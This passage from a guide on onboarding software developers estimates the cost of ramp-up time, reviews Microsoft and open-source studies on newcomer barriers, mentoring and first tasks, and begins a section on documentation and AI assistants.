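The first term is the newcomer's lost output, assuming that output rises in a straight line. The shortfall starts at 1 − p and shrinks to zero over T months, so it averages (1 − p)/2, and multiplying that by T gives the total loss. The second term is the mentor's lost time. The result is in person-months, where one person-month is what an established developer produces in a month.

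Suppose a newcomer starts at a fifth of a colleague's output (p = 0.2), and a mentor gives a tenth of their time for three months (m = 0.1, M = 3). These values are illustrative, and a team should replace them with its own. The loss is 0.8 × 6 ÷ 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.7 person-months for a six-month ramp-up and 5.1 for a twelve-month one. The table also includes the shortest ramp-up estimated in the interviews and a newcomer who starts at half of a colleague's output. The mentoring is the same in every case.

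| Ramp-up time | Lost output if p = 0.2 | Lost output if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.1 person-months | 0.8 person-months |
| 6 months | 2.7 person-months | 1.8 person-months |
| 12 months | 5.1 person-months | 3.3 person-months |

The cost of a newcomer's lost output is the number of months lost times the full monthly cost of an established developer. At an assumed $10,000 a month, the 5.1 months lost on a large project cost $51,000. A team's annual loss is the loss per newcomer times the number of people who join that year. A team of 20 that replaces three people a year would lose 15.3 of its 240 person-months, or about 6 per cent.

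The formula is most useful for comparing ways to spend effort. With p at 0.2, each month added to the ramp-up means 0.4 person-months of lost work. A month at the start when the newcomer is unable to work, because access or equipment hasn't arrived, means a whole person-month lost, two and a half times as much. Some of the IBM newcomers waited up to two months for a working setup, and fixing that kind of delay often takes little effort. Doubling the mentor's time from a tenth to a fifth would take another 0.3 person-months, so it would save effort overall if it shortened the ramp-up by more than about three weeks.

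A simple calculation also illustrates Brooks's law. Suppose the mentor gives 30 per cent of their time for the first three months and the ramp-up takes twelve. In those three months, the newcomer produces 0.9 person-months of work and the mentor loses 0.9, so the team gains nothing. If the deadline falls before then, the team would have done better without the newcomer.

### Where the formula goes wrong

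The assumption that output rises in a straight line is the most worrying one. In the twelve-month case, it gives a loss of 5.1 person-months. If the newcomer instead reached 80 per cent of a colleague's output after four months and took another eight to close the gap, the loss would be only 3.1. If they stayed at 20 per cent for the first six months and then rose steadily, it would be 7.5. In all three cases, the newcomer starts at the same level and finishes ramping up on the same day, so a manager who can make only one extra observation should estimate the newcomer's output around the middle of the ramp-up.

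Mentoring costs are easy to underestimate because the formula covers only one mentor. Other colleagues also answer questions and spend longer reviewing a newcomer's changes, and someone has to fix the mistakes that reviewers miss. A team can estimate this extra time by asking everyone who works with a newcomer to record the hours they spend on these tasks for one week in the first month and one week in the third.

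Few teams hire enough people to estimate ramp-up time precisely. It usually makes more sense to calculate the cost of a short ramp-up and a long one, and see whether the difference changes the decision to hire. If hiring pays off even with a twelve-month ramp-up and an expensive mentor, there is little point in debating whether the true figure is seven months or nine.

The formula also stops at the point when the newcomer's output matches a colleague's, so it leaves out trust, which grows more slowly. Suppose a team relies on two developers for every risky change to its billing system, and one of them leaves. A year later the replacement completes as many tasks as anyone else, so the team has recovered according to the formula. But the remaining expert may still make or check most of the risky changes, and a release that depends on those changes can go no faster than that one person works.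 If the expert then leaves too, the team can't replace them within a year, however much it spends. According to Peking University's summary of Zhou's research, a project has to both bring newcomers up to speed and keep long-term developers who can carry out its critical tasks.

The manager can make a separate estimate by listing the changes planned for the next year that the team would entrust to only one or two people, then adding up the months of work. If the total is close to the time those people have available, adding another newcomer won't by itself relieve the shortage for a long time. Moving some of the experts' routine work to the newcomer might help sooner, because a newcomer can take over routine tasks within months.

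## Finding out what holds a newcomer back

A manager who knows what each month of ramp-up costs still has to find out what is causing the delay. The obvious way is to ask people who have recently joined. Rastogi and colleagues did this at Microsoft in the survey half of their 2015 study, and other researchers have asked similar questions in open-source projects, where the code is public and many contributors are volunteers. Respondents in both settings complain about documentation and set-up, but much of what they report depends on who had stayed long enough to be asked.

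### What new hires at Microsoft blamed

Rastogi and colleagues interviewed four developers for half an hour each and used the answers to list factors that might lengthen or shorten a newcomer's ramp-up time. They then sent a survey to 1,189 developers who had been at Microsoft for 6 to 13 months, long enough to have met the obstacles but not so long that they would have forgotten them. 411 people (about 35 per cent) completed it.

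About two thirds of respondents (267) said that missing documentation lengthened the time to a first check-in, while 75 said that it shortened it and 63 saw no effect or didn't know.

Some of the 75 respondents who said that missing documentation reduced their delay probably misread the question, which asked whether the lack of something increased a delay. Missing documentation might speed somebody up by forcing them to ask a colleague sooner, but it's hard to believe that this happened to nearly a fifth of respondents. If all 75 meant the opposite of what they ticked, the share blaming documentation would be 84 per cent instead of 66. Documentation is a very common complaint either way, but because errors this large are possible, small differences between factors mean little.

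For the other factors, the paper gives only the most common answer in each of seven product groups, since nobody from the eighth responded. Missing documentation lengthened the time strongly in five groups and moderately in two. Getting access and permissions, working on code that depended on other people's work, and working on legacy code (old code that the team still has to maintain) each lengthened it moderately in most groups. So did preparatory tasks such as practice assignments, though a week of practice delays the first check-in by a week even if it saves two weeks later.

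Several factors, including writing new code instead of fixing faults, finding out who should review a change, and getting a new manager, made no difference in most groups. Joining shortly before a product release had no effect in four groups but a strong one in a fifth. The paper's text also describes moving between products as harmless, but its table shows "don't know" as the most common answer in four of the seven groups. Few people with a year's service can have moved, so the survey can't show whether moving is harmless.

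Nearly all these results were statistically significant. The test appears to compare the answers with an even split between "increase", "decrease" and "no effect or don't know", so a significant result means that respondents leaned towards one answer, not that the factor had a large effect.

When also asked for factors missing from the list, respondents most often named mentorship, followed by documentation, then engineering processes, access and system set-up. People without a mentor said they had lost a significant amount of time. This order isn't comparable with the ratings, because respondents had less reason to write about something they had already rated. But the list for the first check-in, drawn from the four interviews, had not included mentors, so a team that writes its own survey should leave room for answers it didn't expect.

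Some respondents said joining just after a release lengthened their ramp-up because there was little code to write. They may have been learning as fast as anyone else. When a team has little work to hand out, a measure based on check-ins will show a delay regardless of what the newcomer knows.

### What the open-source studies found

Steinmacher, Silva and colleagues (2014), in *A systematic literature review on the barriers faced by newcomers*, collected the evidence on what hinders a first code contribution to an open-source project. In April 2013 they searched four digital libraries and found 291 papers, 96 of them duplicates. Two researchers independently read the titles and abstracts of the rest and agreed on 33. They added nine more papers by the same authors, then read all 42 more closely and kept the 20 that had empirical evidence.

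The review sorts 15 barriers into five categories. One study can count towards several of them.

| Category | Studies | A barrier from one of the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 12 | At Freenet, a peer-to-peer network, 29 people got no reply to their first message and never wrote again |
| Newcomers' previous knowledge | 8 | Students found their unfamiliarity with the subject matter a hindrance |
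| Technical hurdles | 6 | Compiling a product "was a nightmare" because it needed so many other components |
| Finding a way to start | 5 | Freenet's members both encouraged newcomers and gave them a specific task in only 16.7 per cent of cases |
| Documentation | 4 | An out-of-date list of tasks led newcomers to work on a feature that already existed |

(The abstract gives 15 studies for social barriers, but the table in the review lists 12.)

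The middle column is not a reliable ranking of obstacles because the counts depend on where researchers looked. Twelve of the 20 studies used mailing-list archives, where unanswered messages stay on record and can be counted. A failed installation usually leaves no record, and only seven studies used interviews, observation or questionnaires. Just one study reported trouble with setting up a working environment. Yet when the researchers later asked people directly, set-up was the barrier they reported most, according to Steinmacher, Treude and Gerosa (2018), in *Let me in*.

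Researchers have studied unanswered messages far more than set-up, but the findings still conflict. One study in the review found that nearly 80 per cent of newcomers' posts got replies, and that people who got one within 48 hours were more likely to keep taking part. Another, on the data-processing framework Hadoop, found that newcomers who got no answer dropped out no more often than the rest. In a study of Mozilla and GNOME, Zhou and Mockus found that newcomers who got very fast replies had 28 per cent lower odds of becoming long-term contributors in one project and 39 per cent lower odds in the other. They interpreted such replies as a sign of low attention.

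All of these are correlations. A committed newcomer who has already tried two fixes probably writes a clearer question, gets a better answer and stays longer, but the answer may have little to do with why they stay. Telling maintainers to reply faster might therefore keep few extra people.

### Fifty-eight barriers

Interviews can reveal problems that archives don't record. In *Social Barriers Faced by Newcomers Placing Their First Contribution in Open Source*, Steinmacher, Conte and colleagues combined the literature with feedback from nine students who had to contribute to a project as coursework, 24 answers to an open question sent to nine projects, and 36 interviews. The interviewees were 11 experienced members, 16 newcomers who had succeeded, three who were still trying and six who had given up.

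The resulting model contains 58 barriers, of which 45 are technical and 13 social. Steinmacher, Chaves and colleagues (2014), in *Preliminary empirical identification of barriers faced by newcomers to open source software*, list its six categories. The practitioners' own accounts give an example of each:

- Reception issues: a student had to write more than once and wait a week for an answer, and nearly gave up.
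- Newcomers' characteristics: a developer who later became an experienced member had once abandoned a bug because he was too shy to ask for help.
- Orientation: a man who gave up on Hadoop said that he would have started if somebody had pointed him in a direction.
- Cultural differences: a Brazilian newcomer to LibreOffice took a German colleague's directness for rudeness.
- Technical hurdles: a newcomer met so many errors while building the product that he had not yet had time to look at the code.
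- Documentation problems: a newcomer following a project's wiki kept running into errors because the instructions were out of date.

The technical barriers outnumber the social ones by more than three to one, whereas social interaction ranked first in the literature review. Neither count measures which kind does more harm. The number of barriers also depends on how finely the researchers divide them. *Let me in* lists 57 in seven categories for essentially the same model.

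Six of the 13 social barriers concern how newcomers communicate, such as sending unclear messages, having weak English or not thanking people for answers. Only experienced members mentioned these in the interviews. Newcomers didn't see their own messages as a problem, although experienced members admitted that their own side could be slow or rude. One experienced member said that if he can't understand a message, he leaves it alone and waits for a better attempt. The newcomer sees only that nobody replied, and would report the problem as an unanswered question.

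### Why companies and volunteer projects give different answers

*Towards the First Code Contribution* (2024) lists poor documentation, not knowing where to start and technical hurdles as barriers, and notes that such barriers exist in both open-source projects and companies. A volunteer who has spent two evenings failing to build the product can quit, while an employee is paid to keep trying. Because of the same faulty installation guide, an open-source project may lose a contributor and a company may lose three days' pay. Open-source researchers therefore mostly study what makes people leave, while company researchers study what makes them slow.

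Newcomers also face different barriers in the two settings. Anyone can download open-source code, but a newcomer at a company may have to wait for access. This is probably why access is a common complaint at Microsoft but is not among the 15 barriers in the open-source review. Open-source newcomers usually have to pick their own first task, as Steinmacher, Conte and Gerosa point out in *Understanding and Supporting the Choice of an Appropriate Task to Start With*, whereas in a company somebody usually assigns it. Finding a task was the second most frequent barrier in the later open-source model, but it is not on the Microsoft list.

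*The Processes of Joining in Global Distributed Software Projects* (Herraiz, Robles and colleagues) compared volunteers and hired developers in the GNOME project. The volunteers typically wrote to a mailing list, later reported a bug, then helped to fix one, and finally changed the code themselves. This usually took two to three years. A second group of 12 developers, whose pattern the researchers associate with paid employment, began all these activities at almost the same time and usually completed the process in under a year.

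That gap is weaker evidence about learning speed than it seems. If a volunteer gives a project five hours a week (a plausible guess), 30 months come to about 650 hours. An employee working 40 hours a week works about 1,700 hours in ten months. The volunteer might therefore take three times as many months but still need fewer hours. Volunteers also had to obtain permission to change the code, so they may have spent some of those months earning trust.

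Herraiz and colleagues included only developers who had made at least 1,000 changes and were still active in 2004, so their sample excludes anyone who gave up. The Microsoft survey has a milder form of the same problem, because it reached only people who had stayed for at least six months. Someone who resigned in the third month because nobody would answer questions may have met the worst obstacles but never received the survey. The open-source interviews do include six people who gave up, but they miss anyone who failed to build the product and never contacted the project.

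A company can partly fix this by asking everyone who leaves or changes teams in their first year what held them up. It should ask soon, through someone other than the newcomer's manager.

Volunteer projects sometimes have a reason to leave an obstacle in place. Steinmacher and colleagues cite findings that some entry barriers led to better contributions later because they filtered newcomers. A project with three maintainers and hundreds of casual contributors may need such a filter. A company has already filtered its new hires through job interviews, so an installation guide that a third of them can't follow only wastes money.

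### Complaints and delays

Reported barriers are different from measured delays. The Microsoft study contains both, which allows a rough comparison between product groups, provided that the anonymous labels refer to the same groups throughout the paper. In the logs, one group stood out because even its slower newcomers made their first check-in fairly soon. Yet respondents from that group said that three factors strongly lengthened ramp-up time, more factors than in any other group but one. Of the two groups with the longest delays, the slowest had no survey respondents, and respondents from the other rated only documentation that badly.

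The groups with the most serious complaints were not the ones with the longest delays. This evidence is weak because it covers only a handful of groups, and the people in the logs may not be the people who answered the questions. Still, a manager who ranked these groups by their complaints would not have started with the one that had the longest delays.

Complaints, like self-ratings, leave out problems that newcomers don't notice. A newcomer who spends a month reading the wrong half of the code may never find out and so remember the month as normal. Newcomers may also blame "documentation" for almost any gap in their knowledge, because somebody could have written the answer down.

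How often people mention a barrier is also a poor guide to how much time they lose to it. Suppose all ten of a company's recent hires complain that they lost four hours each to an outdated wiki, and two also complain that they waited three weeks for access to a database. The wiki gets five times as many complaints, but the ten hires lost only 40 hours to it in total, while the two lost up to 240 hours waiting for access, at 40 hours a week, though less if they could do other work in the meantime. If you asked the hires only "What held you up?", the wiki would rank first. Asking "How many hours did you lose to it?" is better, but people are bad at remembering hours six months later.

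### A diagnosis from the first weeks

The following procedure avoids some of these problems by recording delays as they happen. It is a judgement based on the evidence above, and it can help a team find likely causes but not confirm them.

For the first four weeks, the newcomer keeps a log of every stoppage longer than half an hour. Each entry records what the newcomer was trying to do, when the trouble began, when they asked for help, and when and how the trouble ended. How it ended usually identifies the missing knowledge better than the newcomer's complaint does. "The documentation is bad" could refer to any of the six parts of project knowledge, but if the trouble ended when an administrator granted a permission, the problem was access.

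Reviewers should add entries of their own for gaps that the newcomer hasn't noticed.

| Symptom | Part to suspect | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| After several days, the newcomer still can't build and run the product | Access and working environment | An established colleague follows the same instructions on a clean machine |
| The change works, but it comes back because of missing tests or waits with the wrong reviewer | Tools and procedures | Look for the broken rule in anything the newcomer was told to read |
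| The newcomer searches for days for the place to make a change, or a fix breaks something elsewhere | Code structure | Name the right file and see whether the work speeds up |
| The code does what the newcomer intended, but the result is wrong for the customer | Subject matter | Ask the newcomer to work out one correct result by hand |
| A fix removes something the team built on purpose, or questions go to people who can't answer them | People and past decisions | Ask whom the newcomer would consult about three parts of the product |
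| The newcomer follows instructions correctly and they fail, or repeats work that somebody has just finished | Recent changes | Compare the date of the instructions with the latest changes |

Some symptoms fit two rows. A failed build can come from a missing permission or a recently outdated guide, and testing on the clean machine won't always distinguish the two. If the colleague's build also fails, the instructions or the product are at fault, and the history of recent changes should show which. If it succeeds, the cause is probably the newcomer's access or equipment.

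The times in the log matter as much as the symptoms. Suppose a newcomer is stuck for 12 working hours on a question about the code that a colleague then answers in ten minutes. If the newcomer asked after one hour, the team took 11 hours to respond. If the newcomer asked after 11 hours, they were reluctant to ask or didn't know whom to ask. A better diagram of the code might have prevented either delay, but the same cause could still delay the next question.

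After four weeks, the manager adds up the hours for each part and starts with the part that has the largest total, even if another has more entries. One newcomer's log can reflect bad luck, such as an administrator's holiday, but when two or three newcomers in a row lose most of their time to the same part, the cause is almost certainly in the project. An administrator can fix access in an afternoon, whereas helping newcomers understand code structure and past decisions usually takes a mentor, a better choice of tasks or better records.

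Occasionally the log will be nearly empty even though the newcomer has finished very little. The newcomer may be hiding the stoppages, which a mentor who sits with them for a morning will usually notice. Or they may be working steadily on a task that is far too large. One experienced open-source member described newcomers who choose a huge task and expect to finish it in a few days, and a manager can make the same mistake when choosing a task for a newcomer.

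## Assigning a mentor and a first task

Some delays in a newcomer's log recur in different forms because the newcomer has questions that only a colleague can answer or is working on an unsuitable task. A manager can reduce both kinds of delay by choosing a mentor and the first few tasks before the newcomer arrives. Mentoring probably helps, but nobody has reliably measured how much.

### What a mentor adds to the documentation

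A mentor is an established colleague who takes responsibility for helping a particular newcomer. Much of what mentors explain could go into a document, and some of it should, but a document helps only a reader who knows there is something to look up. The programmer who mistakenly changed the total in the billing report had no reason to search for a tax rule, because the total looked to her like an ordinary bug. If she had described her plan to a mentor, the mentor would probably have told her about the rule.

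Besides explaining past decisions, a mentor can help a stuck newcomer by looking at the problem on their screen, even if nobody has seen it before. The mentor can also choose a task that suits what the newcomer already knows, and introduce them to colleagues who know particular parts of the system, such as the payment code, so they don't have to guess whom to ask or approach a stranger.

In *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (Ju, Sajnani and colleagues, 2021), mentors set up environments, introduced the team, answered questions and assigned tasks. Of the 18 interviewed developers who had a mentor, 14 found the mentor helpful. Newcomers felt free to ask a mentor "dumb" questions. One developer got a similar benefit from an online channel where experienced colleagues answered questions quickly. Mentors therefore help partly by making newcomers comfortable asking questions, and a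 team with nobody available to mentor can still provide some of that comfort with little effort.

There is little evidence on whom to choose as a mentor. Some of the managers at Microsoft mentioned communication skills, but according to *The Multifaceted Nature of Mentoring in OSS* (2025), few studies of open-source projects have looked at the personal qualities people expect of a good mentor. It seems sensible to pick someone who has time and likes explaining things, even if another colleague knows the code slightly better.

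### What mentoring costs the mentor

The most obvious drawback of mentoring is the time it takes. Fagerholm, Guinea and colleagues (2014) observed a programme for student contributors and concluded, in *The Role of Mentoring and Project Characteristics for Onboarding*, that mentoring takes significant time and effort. The cost example earlier used a tenth of a mentor's time for three months, which is about 52 hours for someone working 40 hours a week. Much of that time comes as interruptions, which probably take more time from the mentor's own work than the minutes they last.

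A mentor also takes a risk. One open-source mentor interviewed for *A Case Study of Implicit Mentoring, Its Prevalence, and Impact in Apache* (Feng, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) worried that a mentee would leave and that she would have to maintain code she might have been better off writing herself. Another interviewee said that mentors get no recognition, so "they are a mentor once and then they leave".

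Feng and colleagues also surveyed 231 contributors to the Apache Software Foundation's open-source projects about mentoring during everyday work. Among contributors who had been mentored this way, 86 per cent were satisfied, compared with 72 per cent of those who had mentored others. Only about 6 per cent of the people contacted responded, so contributors who care about mentoring are probably overrepresented.

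The work may also fall unevenly. *Implicit Mentoring* (Feng, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same team, reports that 31 per cent of women's comments on pull requests contained mentoring, compared with 16 per cent of men's. The women's figure is uncertain because it comes from only 420 comments by 42 people. If some people do much more mentoring than others, a manager who counts only code will underrate those who mentor most.

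A manager can reduce the mentor's other work, count mentoring in performance reviews and share mentoring duties among the team. Fagerholm and colleagues suggest limiting how long a mentorship lasts and offering the mentor something in return, such as help with tasks that would otherwise be neglected.

### Mentored students in four open-source projects

Fagerholm and colleagues found that students with mentors made more than twice as many changes as other newcomers to the same projects. The students were in a programme that Facebook ran with universities in the first half of 2013. About 120 of them joined nine open-source projects in teams of four to eight, and an experienced developer from each project acted as mentor. The programme began with a three-day event at Facebook's offices in California, where the mentors introduced the code, tools and procedures. The students then worked remotely.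 The mentors steered them towards small tasks at first, and the students later chose harder ones themselves.

The researchers studied four of the projects over 16 weeks. They counted commits, the open-source equivalent of check-ins, and compared the students with a random sample of developers who had joined the same projects on their own.

| Project | Commits by mentored students | Commits by other newcomers | Ratio |
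|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlin KJ2K | 11 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Phabricator | 26 | 11 | 2.4 |
| Ruby on Rails | 40 | 17 | 2.4 |
| Socket.IO | 21 | 9 | 2.3 |

(The paper's text describes the difference as "about three times", which doesn't match its own counts.)

The two groups were not randomly assigned, and they differed in much more than mentoring. The universities selected the students, who stated their project preferences and did the work as part of their studies. The organiser had chosen the projects mainly because each had a mentor with time to spare. The other newcomers had joined for their own reasons, and some may have wanted to fix only one bug. Hours worked could explain the whole difference in commits. If the students worked ten hours a week and the others four, the students would have made 2.5 times as many commits even if mentoring had no effect.

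The comparison group adds a further bias. The researchers left out each project's most active developers because a newcomer can settle in without reaching that level, but this also removes any unmentored newcomer who did exceptionally well. The timing of the 16 weeks creates a bias in the opposite direction. The period began for the students when the programme started, but for the others one week before their first commit, which leaves out anyone who tried to contribute and failed.

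The mentored students and the unmentored newcomers both did best in Ruby on Rails, the oldest project, and worst in Kotlin KJ2K, the youngest. The ratio between the two groups hardly changed across projects. Fagerholm and colleagues suggest from the students' results that deliberate onboarding may have a greater effect in mature projects, but the simpler explanation is that both groups found more they could do in the mature project.

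The study is reasonable evidence that combining selection, training, mentoring and graded tasks gets people contributing early, but it doesn't show how much mentoring alone would achieve.

### Mentoring during code review

Mentoring can also happen without a programme, when a reviewer explains a comment. Feng and colleagues call this implicit mentoring. They count a comment only if it gives a reason along with a suggestion, an instruction or a way to fix an error. For example, they count a comment that tells someone to run a certain tool before submitting because it would have caught the problem, but not one that only says the change has no test.

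Two researchers labelled 384 comments by hand and used them to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. They ran it on 511,314 comments from 37 Apache projects and found implicit mentoring in 27 per cent of pull requests but only about one in seven comments. Most reviewers therefore have plenty of chances to add a reason to their comments. Adding one takes a minute or two and needs no meeting.

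In *Implicit Mentoring*, the mentor had joined the project more than six months before the other person in only about half of the cases. In about a third, the two had joined within six months of each other, and in the remaining 16 per cent the mentor was the newer of the two. A developer who joined a few months ago can therefore help a newcomer, and may remember the set-up problems better than longer-serving colleagues do.

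Contributors who had received at least one mentoring comment submitted more complex changes than those who had received none, and the files they changed had more connections to other files. The group averages differed by 0.29 to 0.41 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen contributor with mentoring would score higher than one without it about 58 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

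This is weak evidence that the comments helped, because the analysis compares the most complex pull requests in each group. Someone who has submitted 40 pull requests has had many more chances to receive an explanation and to write something complex than someone who has submitted two. A complex change also gives reviewers more to explain. Nobody assigned contributors to receive mentoring, so the comments may be a result of the harder work rather than its cause.

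Feng and colleagues also found that the share of comments containing mentoring fell slightly as contributors submitted more pull requests (a correlation of −0.16). Contributors may need less mentoring as they learn, but reviewers may also explain less to people they know.

### Issues labelled for beginners

Many open-source projects put a label such as "good first issue" on tasks that suit newcomers. A company can do the same with its own task list. The label helps newcomers find a task, but they may still need help to finish it.

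Tan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?*, examined 48,402 closed GitHub issues labelled as good first issues. They defined experts as the top fifth of a project's contributors over the previous year, and newcomers as people with fewer than three commits. Experts took part in nearly 70 per cent of the issues, usually with one expert making two comments. Of the newcomers who got a reply from an expert, half got it within 8.5 hours, but a tenth waited more than 56 days. Unclear questions, outdated issues and busy experts caused most of the longest waits.

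The projects in this study were among the heaviest users of these labels, yet labelled issues made up less than 2 per cent of their issues. Suitable tasks are scarce, so it makes sense to reserve a few before a newcomer arrives.

Tan and colleagues found that newcomers were more likely to contribute successfully when an expert was involved, but less likely to stay with the project. The first result may arise partly because successful contributions led to expert involvement. The researchers collected comments on the resulting pull requests as well as on the issues, so an expert who reviewed a finished fix could count as involved.

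The second result could arise even if help had no effect on who stays. Suppose that 50 well-prepared newcomers and 50 less prepared ones join a project, and that 30 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second will stay whether or not anyone helps them. Experts help 10 of the well-prepared newcomers and 40 of the others. Of the 50 who got help, 7 stay (14 per cent), while 13 of the 50 who got none stay (26 per cent). Help appears to nearly halve the number who stay, but only because most of it went to the less prepared newcomers. Tan and colleagues conclude that newcomers' ability and willingness are the main factors.

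There is other evidence that support doesn't make volunteers stay. According to Feng and colleagues, a 2015 study of Mozilla by Labuschagne and Holmes found that newcomers valued mentorship programmes, but that these often didn't lead to long-term contribution. This matters a great deal to an open-source project, where a maintainer may spend evenings helping someone who leaves after one fix, but less to a company, whose new hires mostly have other reasons to stay. A company mainly needs to know whether mentoring makes people productive sooner, which retention figures don't measure.

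### Three ways to choose the first tasks

Ju and colleagues identified three strategies that managers at Microsoft used to choose a newcomer's first tasks.

The most common approach among managers was to give newcomers simple tasks first, then gradually harder ones. One manager gave newcomers trivial bugs or configuration settings in the first week, then small bugs or simple features for two or three weeks. The newcomers then spent three to nine months becoming expert in one area, and eventually designed new features. This approach lets the manager choose each task for what it teaches. It also gives the newcomer frequent successes, which 88 per cent of the developers surveyed said would build a newcomer's confidence. However, newcomers may soon stop learning from simple tasks.

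Most managers then kept newcomers in one area, which builds confidence and a sense of ownership. Others moved them around several areas, so that they met more colleagues and could follow more of the team's conversations. A team that relies on one expert for part of its product has a good reason to keep a newcomer in that part.

Under the second strategy, called "Priority-First" in the paper, the newcomer takes whatever is at the top of the team's list. The team benefits from the work immediately, and four of the six developers who joined teams under pressure started this way. Eight of the 12 who experienced it described their tasks as challenging, and one said she had no confidence while working on an urgent task. Another enjoyed it because his colleagues were too busy to mind mistakes or questions. Both managers who used this strategy had newcomers work alongside an experienced developer,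 which probably makes the hard tasks manageable.

"Exploration-Based" tasks, such as building a prototype of a new tool, are deliberately vague. They give an experienced developer freedom and a sense of ownership. They also suit new teams, where everyone is still learning. A junior developer who got such a task still had nothing to deliver when the researchers interviewed him. He felt under pressure because his colleagues delivered more often, even though his manager had told him that the purpose was to learn.

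In the survey, 86 per cent of managers used the gradual strategy for junior developers, but 49 per cent used it for senior ones. More than a quarter gave senior developers exploratory work. These percentages come from 37 managers, about 5 per cent of those invited.

In the interviews, 12 of the 15 managers said they moved newcomers from simple to complex tasks, but only 14 of the 32 developers had started that way. Twelve developers had been given the next task in order of priority, a strategy that only two managers reported. The managers and developers were separate samples, so the difference may exist because they came from different teams. Managers may also have described their plans, while developers described what happened once a deadline approached. A manager can check for this by comparing the tasks planned for the last newcomer with the ones that person did.

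Ju and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the three strategies shortened ramp-up, and they call for experiments to compare them. Until someone runs those experiments, the gradual approach is the safest default, provided that the first tasks are easy to undo as well as simple. For example, changing a payment server's timeout takes one line of code, but it is a bad first task because the effects of a mistake could be hard to undo.

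### A trivial change on the first day

The Microsoft organisation mentioned earlier, which had about 4,000 developers, gave new hires a trivial first pull request as an experiment. Houck and colleagues report that the time to the first pull request improved by 30 per cent. Over their first twelve months, these new hires also completed 23 per cent more pull requests than a control group.

The paper doesn't report how the organisation formed the two groups or how many new hires were in them. The 4,000 is the size of the whole organisation, and the number who joined during the experiment must have been much smaller.

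Based on interviews with participants, Houck and colleagues attribute the result to what newcomers set up and learn by submitting any change, even a trivial one. This is plausible because every later change needs the same environment, tools and procedures. A newcomer who has already worked through them to fix a typo doesn't have to do so while fixing a difficult bug.

The time saved at the start is far too short to explain the result by itself. If new hires would otherwise have taken 20 days to submit their first pull request, a 30 per cent improvement would save six days, or less than 2 per cent of a year. Most of the 23 per cent must come from a lasting change in how the newcomers worked or from another difference between the groups.

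Teams may have chosen whether to take part. A manager who has a small task ready on the first day has probably also arranged access, a mentor and a sensible second task, so new hires on that team would have done well anyway. If the control group joined in an earlier year, changes in tools or in the team's work could also explain part of the gap.

The pull request count may also be misleading. Someone whose first pull request was one line long may get used to submitting small ones. A developer could submit 123 pull requests in a year instead of 100, or 23 per cent more, by dividing the same work into smaller pieces. The habit may still be useful, because small changes are often easier to review.

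The earlier Microsoft study is another reason for caution, because a quick first check-in didn't predict a quick ramp-up afterwards. A convincing test would assign new hires at random within each team and compare the files they changed and the tasks they finished as well as their pull requests. A manager doesn't need to wait for such a test, since correcting a typo takes very little time, but shouldn't count on 23 per cent more output.

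### Combining mentor and task

None of these studies tested a particular combination of mentor and task, so the plan below is a judgement. The manager should choose the two together, because a mentor who doesn't know the code in the first task can only pass questions on. Naming a deputy mentor also helps. In nearly 30 per cent of the open-source communities that Tan and colleagues sampled, one expert did most of the mentoring, and a newcomer there could be stuck while that person is away.

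On the first day, the newcomer submits a trivial change with the mentor close by. The newcomer then does three or four small but real tasks in the same part of the product, so that what they learn from one is useful in the next. Before each task, the mentor explains its purpose and who depends on it. One developer at Microsoft who hadn't had this kind of overview found it hard even to ask for help.

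At least one early task should require a conversation with another colleague. Of the 38 tasks for which Ju and colleagues discussed social contact, 29 strengthened the newcomer's connection with the team. But the first tasks shouldn't depend on another team's approval. One newcomer was held up because other teams wouldn't review the pull requests for a feature. Waiting like this damages confidence as well as the schedule.

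The mentor and newcomer might talk every day for the first two weeks and once or twice a week after that. They should agree on how long the newcomer will try to solve a problem alone before asking for help, perhaps an hour. Over time, the mentor can answer more questions by asking where the newcomer would look first. An experienced newcomer can move through the simple tasks faster but still needs a mentor, because they don't know why this team made its decisions.

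Even a well-planned pairing can fail. *Guiding the way*, a review of research on mentoring in open-source projects, mentions mentors who feel unappreciated and mentees whose interests don't match the work. The table lists warning signs a manager can notice within the first months.

| Sign | Likely problem | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| The mentor can't describe what the newcomer did this week | They have stopped meeting | Put short meetings in both calendars and take other work off the mentor |
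| The newcomer takes most questions to somebody else | The mentor is too busy, hard to approach or knows a different part of the code | Ask the newcomer privately, then make the other person the mentor if both agree |
| The newcomer still asks the same kind of question in the third month | The mentor solves problems without explaining them | Have the newcomer propose an answer before the mentor gives one |
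| Two weeks pass with nothing to review | The task is too large or too vague | Cut out a piece that the newcomer can finish in two days |
| The newcomer finishes every task easily but can't explain how the changes affect customers | The tasks are too simple or unconnected | Assign a small feature that the newcomer follows from request to release |
| The mentor's own work is late, or the mentor refuses to do it again | Nobody allowed for the cost | Shorten the mentorship or share it between two people |

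Sometimes a manager can't tell whether the mentor or the task is at fault. A newcomer who has produced nothing for two weeks may have an impossible task, or a reasonable one and nobody to ask. Changing the task first is usually better, because it takes a day and embarrasses nobody. If the newcomer also gets stuck on a task that the last two newcomers finished without trouble, the manager should look at the mentoring.

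## Writing documentation and using AI assistants

Many questions that newcomers ask a mentor have the same answer every time, so a team could write the answer down once. Kara, İsmail and colleagues (2026) report in *LACY* that senior developers at Beko, a home appliance manufacturer with 50,000 employees, spent 10 to 20 hours on each new hire and often repeated themselves. An AI assistant can also answer some of these questions without taking up a colleague's time. Newcomers often complain about missing documentation, but few researchers have measured how much time better documents save.

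### What to write down

The table lists suggested documentation for each of the six parts of project knowledge. The suggestions are judgements based on the problems newcomers describe.

| Part | Worth writing down | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access and working environment | Each permission a newcomer needs, who grants it, and installation steps that work on a clean machine | The steps stop working after an update |
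| Tools and procedures | The path of one typical change from task to release, including tests and reviewers | Each step is on a different page |
| Code structure | Where to start reading, and what the code does during two or three common operations | The document describes the architecture and stops there |
| Subject matter | The rules the product must follow, each with a worked example | Only someone who already knows the subject can follow it |
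| People and past decisions | Who knows each area, and the reasons for anything that looks like a mistake | Nobody writes it down before the experts leave |
| Recent changes | What changed in the last few months, and which documents are now wrong | The team updates the code and nothing else |

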